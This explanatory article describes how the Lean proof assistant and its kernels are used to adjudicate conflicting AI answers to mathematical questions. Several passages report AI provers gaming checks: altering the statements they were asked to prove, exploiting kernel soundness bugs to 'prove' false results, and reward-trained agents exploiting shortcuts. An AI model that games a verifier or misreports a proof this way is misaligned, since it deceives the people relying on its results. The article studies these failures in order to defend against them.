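# Using proof assistants to settle conflicting mathematical answers from AI models

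## How a proof assistant can decide between two answers

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a computer checks every step. Mathematicians have used such programs for decades to guard against errors in their own proofs. Now, when two AI models give incompatible answers to a mathematical question, someone can translate the question into the formal language and see which answer has a proof that the computer accepts. Some people would treat the computer's result as decisive. Others warn that the translated question may differ from the original, and some want experts to make the final judgment regardless of the result.

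### Conflicting answers

Language models often reach different answers to the same problem, and a single model may do so from one attempt to the next. In *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, Feng and Shi (2026) study answer selection, which means choosing among the candidate answers without knowing the correct one. The usual method is a majority vote over many attempts, which fails whenever the correct answer is in the minority. A vote also can't settle a disagreement between two strong models that give one answer each. Another method uses a reward model, a second AI model that scores each answer, but the scores come without reasons and don't guarantee that an answer is correct.

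An expert could read both solutions, but there are few experts and there is now a lot of machine-written mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" that existed well before AI, because no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. About 45% of the papers came with formal code, and a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the others.

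Models can disagree in three ways. They may give different values for the same quantity, say 3 and 4. One may offer a proof of a conjecture and the other a disproof. Or one may offer a proof and the other object that it has a gap, without saying whether the theorem is true. The first two disagreements are about a statement, which a proof assistant can prove or refute. The third is about an argument, so both models may be right even if there is a formal proof of the theorem, one about the theorem and the other about the gap.

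### What Lean checks

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians and AI laboratories use most in 2026. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hardly anyone starts such a proof from nothing, because a new proof can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Lean's library, Mathlib. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean over its competitors. Mathlib also helps in a dispute because experts have reviewed its definitions. If both sides accept its definition of a prime number or a continuous function, they at least agree on what those terms mean.

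A small core program in Lean, the kernel, decides whether to accept a proof. Lean's notation, search tools and automation help a person or a model build the proof, which Lean then translates into a minimal language for the kernel to check. The manual *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the developers isolated the kernel to make the system more trustworthy. A bug in the automation may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should still reject it. Because kernels can have bugs too, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running a proof through several independent checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels for this purpose.

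The kernel checks a proof of a particular formal statement, which is the claim as someone has written it in Lean. The statement and the proof are separate pieces of code, and a statement can be well formed but false. The Xena post gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this statement because it type-checks, which shows only that the symbols fit together. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is trivially false, and the kernel should never accept a proof of it.

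A Lean user can type-check a statement before anyone has proved it by writing `sorry` where the proof belongs. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, the record of a forum for Lean users, Kyle Miller explains that `sorry` invokes an axiom from which anything follows, and that only convention treats it as an unfinished proof. Kevin Buzzard adds that later results which rely on it still compile. This matters in a dispute because a long proof may depend on one `sorry` several files away. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but `sorryAx` means the proof is unfinished. Any other added axiom makes the result conditional. If a model adds the hardest lemma as an axiom and then derives its answer, it has shown only that the answer follows from the lemma.

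### Translating a statement and translating a proof

Translating ordinary mathematical text into Lean is called autoformalization, and AI systems now do much of it. A formal statement has to be faithful, meaning that it says what the original question meant. If the aim is only to learn whether the statement holds, the formal proof doesn't have to be faithful, so a model can replace the original argument with a different one. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, explains in software terms that once the statement is correct, the contents of the proof are in theory irrelevant and only its existence matters.

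That freedom is a problem when the conflict is over a gap in a proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a bad proof of the true theorem that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 satisfies p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user gave ChatGPT-6 the bad proof and asked for a Lean version, the chatbot found the correct factors and returned a correct proof, which compiled.

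Suppose that one model had written the bad proof and another had objected to it. The Lean proof shows that the first model was right about the theorem, but it does not test the second model's objection, which was also right. Formalizing the disputed step as a separate statement sometimes helps. Here the step is that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every real x, and checking x = 0 refutes it. But this works only if the step is false. If the objection is that a true step does not follow from the lines before it, Lean is little help, because "the earlier lines imply this step" is automatically true when the step is true, and a prover may prove it in a way that the original author never thought of.

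### From a question to a verdict

When the conflict is over a value, the first step is to make a template, which is the question written as a formal statement with a blank for the answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, call this blank an answer slot. They have an AI model translate the question together with one candidate answer, keep the first translation that type-checks, and remove the answer from it. Their method follows that of Feng and Shi, who wanted to save computing time by translating once instead of once per candidate. A shared template also seems fairer, because two separate translations might differ in more than the answer, and each model's answer could then be proved correct for its own version of the question.

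Each candidate answer then goes into the slot. A whole number fits unchanged, while other answers need some rewriting. For example, the interval [0, 2) becomes `Set.Ico 0 2`. Someone also has to check that the answer actually answers the question. A model asked to find all real x with x² = 4 could reply "the set of all x such that x² = 4", and Lin and colleagues point out that Lean will accept a proof that this is correct. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of research problems in Lean, uses a placeholder in questions such as "What is the smallest n such that P(n)?", and the solver must replace it with a concrete value.

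Once the slot is filled with each answer, Lean type-checks the resulting statements, using `sorry` in place of the missing proofs. Normally "the answer is 3" and "the answer is 4" both pass, so this step cannot decide between them. A prover, an AI system that searches for formal proofs, then tries to prove each statement and its negation. The negation must apply to the whole statement. For example, the negation of "every number with property A has property B" is "some number with property A lacks property B", not "every number with property A lacks property B", which would be a different problem. If the models disagree about whether a conjecture is true, no slot is needed, because the two candidates are the conjecture and its negation.

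The last step is to check whatever the prover has found. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool named comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in one file, with `sorry` for the proof, and the prover submits another file. Comparator confirms that the two statements match, including every definition they use, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it. Matching the statements matters because Lin and colleagues found that provers without the team's special training frequently altered the statement they were supposed to prove. Several research groups have automated most of this process, though some of their systems choose an answer without waiting for a proof.

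### What each outcome allows one to conclude

| Outcome | What follows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of one candidate | That candidate is correct for the formal statement; if the answer is unique, its rival is wrong | The statement may not be faithful to the question |
| Lean accepts a refutation of one candidate | That candidate is wrong for the formal statement; its rival may be wrong too | The statement may be false for reasons that have nothing to do with the candidate |
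| Lean accepts proofs of both | No verdict if the question has a unique answer | The template, an added axiom or the kernel is at fault |
| Lean has a proof of neither | No verdict | The search may have been too short, or no proof may exist |

The form of the template affects how much work it takes to decide between two answers. If the template is "this quantity equals ___", a proof that the answer is 4 needs only one more line to rule out 3, because the quantity cannot equal both. A looser template requires a separate proof that the other answer is wrong.

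Refuting one answer establishes the other only if the two exhaust the possibilities, and two models can easily both be wrong. A refutation may also mean that the formal statement was wrong. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), a proving system proved the negation of a number theory exercise because an AI model's translation of it into Lean was ill-posed. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, found several misstated conjectures in the same way, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. A short disproof of a famous problem is immediately suspicious, but if the problem is obscure, a reader might well mistake the disproof for an answer to the original question.

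If a question has only one answer, proofs of two different values show that something has gone wrong. Lin and colleagues discuss a problem about how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The answer is 3. The AI translation dropped the condition that each child gets 4 candies and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6.

Contradictory assumptions are even worse, since anything follows from a contradiction. In a sample from the same paper's training data, the task is to find a⁵ + 1/a⁵, where a is a real number and a + 1/a = 1. No such real number exists, because the sum is at least 2 for positive a and at most −2 for negative a. Any proposed answer can therefore be proved, and the prover's output includes the remark that 0, 8 and 4 all seem to pass. Presumably a was meant to be a complex number, in which case the answer is 1.

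Proofs of both a statement and its exact negation are a more serious problem, because a translation error cannot produce them. Either an added axiom is inconsistent with the rest, or the kernel has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, that exploited such a bug. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof within three days to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and that the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. Before the fix, anyone who exploited the bug could have "proved" either side of any dispute.

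When the prover finds no proof for either candidate, the failed search is weak evidence at best about which one is right, even if the prover came closer to proving one of them. The system of Moalla and colleagues proved 78 of 100 formal conjectures in a sample whose solutions mathematicians already knew, and failed on the other 22. Its successful attempts on various problems took up to 95 hours of active work, so a user who stopped the longest search after a day would have recorded "no proof" for a provable statement.

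Even an unlimited search would fail to settle some statements. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) compare Lean's logic with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus an axiom that infinitely many very large infinite sets of a certain kind exist. They prove that the two systems have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any such system, if it is consistent, leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. When a prover finds nothing, its user has no general way to tell whether the statement is one of these or is merely hard.

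### How many natural numbers have a square less than 10?

Suppose that one model answers 3 and another answers 4. The template takes one line of Lean:

```
theorem squares : {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 < 10}.ncard = ANSWER := by sorry
```

ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers, the braces form the set of those whose square is below 10, and `ncard` counts its elements. The statement type-checks with either 3 or 4 in place of `ANSWER`.

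The proof for 4 is short. The squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 4 and 9, all below 10, and any n from 4 upward has a square of at least 16. The collection is therefore {0, 1, 2, 3}, which has four members. This proves 4 and refutes 3, which is the best possible outcome in the table above. The proof needs no `sorry` or added axiom, and every kernel should accept it.

Yet the model that answered 3 may have made no mistake in arithmetic. It presumably counted 1, 2 and 3. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* starts the natural numbers at 0, and the Lean proof depends on that choice. According to Wikipedia's article *Natural number*, some definitions, including the international standard ISO 80000-2, begin with 0, and others begin with 1. If the condition inside the braces is changed to `0 < n ∧ n ^ 2 < 10`, which restricts the count to positive numbers, Lean proves 3 and refutes 4.

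So the models disagree about the meaning of "natural number", and Lean accepts 4 because of a convention its designers chose for reasons unrelated to this question. If the question came from a textbook that starts counting at 1, the right answer is 3, and the proof of 4 is a correct proof about a different set. The test for two accepted values does not catch this, because the template admits only one value. In the Fermat example, the same convention made the statement of a famous theorem false, which a mathematician would notice immediately. Here both answers look reasonable, and the only way to find the problem is to read the statement and ask what the person who posed the question meant by ℕ.

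## The case for letting the checker decide

People who would let the checker decide know that a formal statement can miss the meaning of a question. But they argue that the statement is usually short enough to read, and that once both sides accept it, the rest of the dispute can be settled without anyone's judgment. It no longer matters which model's answer sounded more confident, which company built the model, or how many other models gave the same answer. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Thomas Hales and the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura all lean this way, though they have different concerns.

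### A check that anyone can repeat

Buzzard works at Imperial College London and helps to maintain Mathlib. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a July post on his blog, he writes that nine years earlier he had a mid-life crisis and realized that he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details. This led him to Lean, and he began to argue that proof assistants should have an important role in mathematics.

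Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years to formalize, cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Consistency matters in a dispute because an inconsistent system would prove both answers. Set theory was once inconsistent. Bertrand Russell noticed in 1901 that the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves would have to be an element of itself exactly when it isn't. Hales describes two repairs from the same decade. Zermelo's axioms leave no way to form such a set, and type theory makes its definition a syntax error.

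Lean uses a type theory. For mathematicians trained in set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory into a type theory of this kind, and a version of that type theory back into an extended set theory. Someone who already trusts set theory therefore has little new reason to doubt Lean's logic, though the software that implements it is a separate concern.

De Moura considers AI systems that learn by having Lean accept or reject their work. In his slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, he describes comparator as "a judge for Lean proofs" and warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success, "will exploit every shortcut". If so, the kernel has to be sound for practical as well as philosophical reasons, because training would push models toward exploiting any flaw in it.

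The case for letting the checker decide rests on a check that other people can repeat. If a kernel accepts a proof, the losing side can download the file and run it, using a different kernel if they distrust the official one. A model's stated confidence doesn't affect the check. If an expert vouched for the proof instead, everyone else would have to estimate how careful the expert was, and perhaps whether the expert had a stake in the result.

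### When most of the models are wrong

The usual case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five models independently gets it right 70% of the time. The majority is then right about 84% of the time, and with 25 such models, about 98%.

That calculation holds only if the models' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so an error in a standard textbook or a convention that most of the internet follows could mislead them all. If every model shares the same misconception on one question in five, the vote's accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many models take part.

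Polling one model repeatedly can be worse than asking it once. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. A majority vote over five attempts picks the right answer about 32% of the time. Over 101 attempts, this falls to about 2%, because more attempts make the vote more likely to match the model's most common answer, which here is wrong.

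In July 2026, Buzzard encountered a small case of two AI models agreeing on a false claim. According to long extracts from his post that skybrian shared on the forum Tildes under the same title, he wanted to develop the theory of finite flat group schemes in Lean for his ongoing formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave some classic papers to ChatGPT and Anthropic's model Fable and had them write an exposition together. He read it through, missed a mistake, and passed it to a team called Logos, which had an AI tool for formalization. On the first day of a workshop, Logos told him that one of the claims was false and that they had an explicit counterexample, and he confirmed that they were right.

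Buzzard was struck by the form of the objection, which was a proof that the argument was wrong. If the tool had reported only that it couldn't follow the argument, he would have had to weigh one model's failure against the work of two others and his own reading. The episode shows why an explicit refutation outweighs any number of readers who noticed no error. It is weak evidence about majorities, though, because the two models were working on one document and can hardly count as independent votes, and Buzzard seems to have confirmed the error by eye.

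A proof that the kernel accepts is just as conclusive when nobody can check the answer by eye. Suppose nine models answer that a conjecture is true, and a tenth produces a Lean proof that it is false. The nine answers are some evidence before the proof arrives, but afterwards it makes sense to ask those models for a Lean proof of their own. If any of them had a correct argument, someone could in principle formalize it, and Lean would then accept both the conjecture and its negation. That cannot happen if the kernel is sound, however many models support the conjecture.

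### The unit distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. The disproof constructs a counterexample using a deep theorem in number theory that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. Several mathematicians had seen the argument early, checked it, and said they believed it. Buzzard knew many of them and, by his own account, trusted a few. His first question was whether anyone had formalized the disproof in Lean, and nobody had.

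Six days later the Fields medalist Michael Freedman, chief science officer of Logical Intelligence, emailed Buzzard to say that the company's system had formalized the entire paper. Buzzard and his postdoc Thomas Browning looked at the code and found that it proved that if the theorem from number theory is true, then Erdős's conjecture is false. The theorem itself takes more than 100 pages to prove and depends on large parts of global class field theory, a body of work from the early twentieth century. Buzzard had helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025, and at that time the global part "seemed like a fantasy".

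Even the implication would have mattered in a dispute, because defending the conjecture would then have required challenging a theorem that number theorists have known since the 1960s instead of the new AI-written argument.

On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced on the Lean forum that he had steered ChatGPT, using the new model Sol, to a complete formalization that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The code ran to 1.2 million lines, about half the size of Mathlib. Buzzard ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on his machine, because Lean is also a programming language and a malicious file can execute any command. He writes that some of the code was horrible, but that it contained proofs of really hard theorems in global class field theory.

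The kernel's result matched the conclusion of the mathematicians who had read the paper in May, but it changed what a doubter has to take on trust. In May, a doubter had to rely on the word of a handful of readers, most of whom Buzzard either didn't know well enough or didn't trust enough to settle the matter. By the end of June, a doubter could rely instead on the kernel and a formal statement that takes far less time to read than the proof.

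### The counterexample Buzzard would not read

The second case went much faster. On Saturday 11 July, a correspondent named Akhil told Buzzard that Sol had found another counterexample, and sent him a 12-page PDF. The counterexample concerned a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked roughly 60 years earlier. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same rule holds for finite group schemes, the counterpart of finite groups in algebraic geometry.

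Buzzard replied immediately that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics, and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later Akhil wrote back that Fable had formalized it. Buzzard scanned the 1,076-line file to make sure it wouldn't delete anything from his hard drive, then compiled it on his laptop.

He needed less than five minutes. He checked that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, so that `HopfAlgebra`, for example, meant what mathematicians mean by a Hopf algebra. He also checked that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. "At this point I knew that we had a counterexample," he writes. The counterexample is a group scheme of order 4 in which the fourfold combination does not always give the identity. Akhil then submitted it to Mathlib at Buzzard's suggestion.

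Those five minutes depended on much earlier work. Buzzard had once spent a week on the problem, so he could recognize Grothendieck's question in the formal statement, and Mathlib's contributors had already defined and reviewed the concepts in it. A reader from another field would have needed more time or Buzzard's help. Buzzard avoided refereeing 12 pages of machine-written algebraic geometry on a question where a colleague could reasonably have expected the opposite answer. He would presumably have treated a PDF that claimed to prove the rule the same way.

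### A benchmark that accepts only Lean

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities, has made Buzzard's demand the rule of a benchmark. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe the benchmark's 68 conjectures, which come from the list of problems that Erdős posed or popularized and were all open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs erdosproblems.com, chose the problems for their interest and difficulty.

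An open problem has no answer key, so the designers needed another way to decide whether a model was right. Two older benchmarks ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial, but most open problems don't fit that format because they call for a general proof. Where the test compares a formula with a number computed to high precision, a match is only evidence that the formula is correct. The test programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 the maintainers of one of these benchmarks removed two problems because the programs might miss correct solutions. They also estimate that 10–40% of their problems are impossible because no solution of the requested kind exists.

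Another option is expert grading, which the First Proof project used. Thirty referees reviewed 39 written solutions from AI systems, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom grant that this gives more nuanced verdicts and suits problems that are hard to formalize, but they object that the judgments are subjective and that the referees have to start again with every new system. With Lean, a false conjecture is as fair a task as a true one, and every submission gets the same check.

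Preparing the statements took more human judgment than checking the proofs. The benchmark takes 50 of its 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, the Lean collection of research problems. Where that collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best, and where the original was vague, he chose the question that seemed to capture its spirit. AI wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and warns that errors may exist. Epoch AI was still looking for more expert reviewers when the benchmark came out on 1 September.

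One problem shows how to turn a question about a value into something Lean can decide. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark therefore includes three separate conjectures, one for each number. Proving any one of them would refute the other two, whereas refuting one would leave the other two open. (It is also possible that the usual axioms of set theory don't determine the answer.)

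The test setup assumes that a model may cheat. The model works in one isolated container and comparator checks its submission in another, with no network access in either. Only the source text of the submission passes between them, so a model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib. Someone who accepts the result still has to trust the kernel, comparator and the sandbox around it. Lean runs a public leaderboard on the same principle, where a solution has to be correct and pass comparator but doesn't have to be readable.

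In the official run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. Two of the five results were disproofs, and anyone who had settled those questions by deferring to Erdős, surely the most qualified person to ask, would have been wrong about both. One of the disproofs concerns sets of n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set. In a problem that dates from 1931, Erdős conjectured that N must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

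The extra attempts also show why an accepted proof shouldn't be weighed against failed attempts. Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture in two of four attempts and proved two other conjectures in one of three attempts each. A majority vote would have tied on the first and gone against the correct result on the other two. Bloom has since written informal accounts of the five solutions, but the benchmark didn't require them to record the problems as solved.

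### False proofs that the kernel accepted

Adamczewski and Bloom call an accepted proof definitive. Epoch AI is more careful in a footnote to its announcement, which came five weeks after a false acceptance appeared. It writes that Lean surely has bugs, but that false acceptances should be exceedingly rare and easy enough to recognize.

Ramana Kumar's false disproof of 25 July 2026 concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception. Lean's official kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

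That second acceptance was more worrying, because an independent kernel is supposed to catch the first kernel's mistakes. De Moura explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. The developers had fixed nanoda's bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one, because its developers had ported the relevant part from the official code.

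The developers' one-hour fix went into a patched version of Lean dated 28 July 2026. In the release notes, they acknowledge that the bug could defeat comparator too, and advise anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a hole in Lean's underlying theory, but someone relying on a verdict that week could still have been misled.

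More bugs followed, and AI helped to find many of them. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 had already reported one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did not affect comparator. The notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve changes to the kernel, both repairs and precautions. Two of the bugs, including Kumar's, could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside kernel such as nanoda. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more ways to prove `False`. The release notes of 21 August 2026 describe the fixes. nanoda accepted the false proof in only one of these three cases.

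According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, all three of Selsam's bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. This reassures a mathematician who writes Lean by hand and has no reason to attack the kernel. It helps much less when AI models give conflicting answers, because every proof then comes from an untrusted source and at least one of the systems was probably rewarded in training for getting proofs past Lean.

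When Buzzard ran his five-minute check on 11 July, the official kernel still contained both of the bugs that the developers patched later that month. Both required the submitted file to run its own code inside Lean, and he had scanned the file and satisfied himself that it contained only theorems. He scanned it to protect his hard drive, but this seems to have protected the verdict as well. Nobody could have scanned the 1.2 million lines of the unit distance proof so easily.

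In a November post on Xena, Buzzard takes a middle position between people who think a paper with Lean code must be correct and people who think Lean verification is hardly any evidence of correctness, given a soundness bug and AI systems' tendency to cheat. He gives a series of tests to run on AI-generated code before relying on it.

### How many kernels are enough?

The main response to the bugs has been to add more kernels. In slides published in June, before the Collatz affair, Lean (2026) argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". De Moura thinks the affair supports this, since fooling two programs took two distinct bugs, although users have to keep both programs up to date.

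Lawrence Paulson, known for his work on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew the opposite lesson. Two days after the fix, he wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares using such a checker to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He thinks the trouble is that Lean stores complete proofs for later checking, and that systems that do so seem to put too much into the kernel. Half a century ago, Robin Milner designed a programming language in which only a small set of inference rules can create a theorem, so the proof doesn't need to be stored. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and Paulson doesn't claim that Milner's approach makes a system immune to them.

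The August bugs partly answer Paulson's challenge. For one of them, an OpenAI agent produced two false proofs that the official kernel accepted and nanoda rejects. But people had found that bug by attacking the official kernel, not by noticing that two kernels disagreed, so Paulson could fairly say that a second kernel has yet to save anyone in ordinary use. Still, a user who had run both kernels on either proof would have been warned.

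The more serious difficulty, which also affects voting, is that using several kernels is more reliable than using one only if their mistakes are independent. But lean4lean inherited a bug from code it copied, and nanoda shared one of Selsam's three bugs. Another kernel written from the same description of Lean, perhaps with help from the same AI models, may reproduce the same misunderstanding.

Kernels have an advantage over language models here because people can prove theorems about them. Con-leche, one of the four kernels that de Moura announced in October, is the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there is a model of them in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which they all hold. Since no structure can satisfy a contradiction, con-leche cannot accept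 a proof of `False` as long as set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so the extra safety takes users very little time.

The theorem covers con-leche's program but not the compiler that makes it executable. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate the program into Rust. The result, con-ron, has its own proof that it follows the same checking algorithm, and the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's. A single command now rechecks a project with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. The circularity would matter only if Claude's proof contained an error that happened to exploit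 an undiscovered bug in the official kernel. That seems unlikely, since most of the 2026 bugs took deliberate effort to exploit.

Anyone can also test a kernel in public. The Kernel Arena, which Lean hosts, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026, some of them variants of one another, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97. con-leche accepted none but declined to judge three. Several of the more experimental checkers accepted a few. Developers can download the tests and fix any failures, so a perfect score mostly shows that a kernel avoids known mistakes.

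Fixing a bug in the kernel can also correct earlier verdicts. If the bug let a false proof settle a dispute, the proof file is still there, and the corrected kernel can reject it years later without anyone having to work out why the old kernel accepted it. But someone has to think to run the file again, which is much less likely for an obscure result than for the Collatz conjecture.

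## The case that a checked proof can settle the wrong question

Better kernels reduce the risk that Lean accepts a proof of something false, but they can't ensure that the statement proved is the one in dispute. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, calls the kernel "the sole referee" but warns that Lean can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

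Bastounis and colleagues give a very simple example. Suppose an AI system is asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean, misreads "odd" as "prime", and translates the misread sentence correctly. Lean accepts a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and nothing in its output shows that the question was about odd numbers. Anyone who reads the formal statement would catch this error, but the errors people have made in practice are harder to see because they tend to involve a single symbol.

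### An exponent that rounded down

Terence Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an error in a Lean project on the prime number theorem and related results. The project needed a certain inequality. GitHub Copilot translated it from the informal version, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, proved it very quickly. Someone then pointed out that the formal inequality was the wrong one. In several places it divided natural numbers where the author meant to divide real numbers. Lean discards the remainder when it divides one natural number by another, so 3/2 is 1, and n^(3/2) had become n. In Lean the difference looks like this:

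```
n ^ (3 / 2)              -- natural numbers: 3 / 2 is 1, so this is n
(n : ℝ) ^ (3 / 2 : ℝ)    -- real numbers: the intended power
```

Both expressions type-check. Tao thinks the fault was probably his, because Copilot's version "looked" right and he had not reviewed it carefully enough. He adds that a person formalizing the inequality might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy to prove, but an automated tool may not.

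This slip could favor either side in a dispute. Suppose two models disagree about whether 10n ≥ n^(3/2) for every positive whole number n. The claim fails at n = 400, where the left side is 4,000 and the right side is 8,000. With the rounded exponent it becomes 10n ≥ n, which is true, so the model that was wrong gets a Lean proof. Now suppose they disagree about whether n^(3/2) ≥ 2n for every n from 4 upward. This is true, because n^(3/2) is n times √n, and √n is at least 2. But the rounded version, n ≥ 2n, is false, so the model that was right can't get a proof, and Lean will accept a refutation of its answer.

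The rounded statement is too weak in the 10n example, since it claims less than the original, and too strong in the 2n example, since it claims more. Each error makes only one of the two possible verdicts unreliable. A proof of a statement that is too strong still settles the original question, because it establishes everything the original claimed, but a refutation does not. If the statement is too weak, only a refutation settles the question. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero is too strong and can be refuted, so anyone who denied the theorem would wrongly be judged correct.

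When the models disagree about a value, a template that is too strong may rule out every candidate answer. One that is too weak may accept several, as the one about sharing candies does, and a user who stops at the first proof won't learn that the rival answer can also be proved.

Formal statements that are too weak seem more dangerous in practice than ones that are too strong. An overly strong statement tends to cause visible trouble, because nobody can find the expected proof or a famous theorem appears to have a two-line disproof. When the statement is too weak, the proof assistant accepts a proof, as everyone hoped, so the error is easier to miss.

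Tao calls his case a minor speed bump and still considers the tools a net positive. Someone would eventually have tried to use the inequality in another proof and found that it wasn't the result they needed, so contributors would have corrected the mistake as long as the project's final theorems were stated faithfully. This argument is good for a large project but applies poorly to disputes between models, because the disputed claim is usually the final theorem and nobody uses it afterwards.

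### The easier version of an Erdős problem

A formal statement can also match its source exactly and still not express the question mathematicians had in mind. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover Aristotle on problem 124 from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Within hours, Aristotle had found a proof and written it in Lean.

The problem is whether you can make every whole number by adding entries from three lists, using each entry at most once. The lists are the powers of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27, ...), the powers of 4 (1, 4, 16, 64, ...) and the powers of 7 (1, 7, 49, 343, ...).

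For these bases the answer is yes, and the proof is short. It adds the entries one at a time, in increasing order. When it reaches a power x, the powers of 3 below x add up to at least (x − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3, and the powers of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6. These three sums total at least x − 1. So if the earlier entries make every number up to their total, adding x makes every number up to the new total. The same argument works for any bases whose fractions (here 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6) add up to at least 1.

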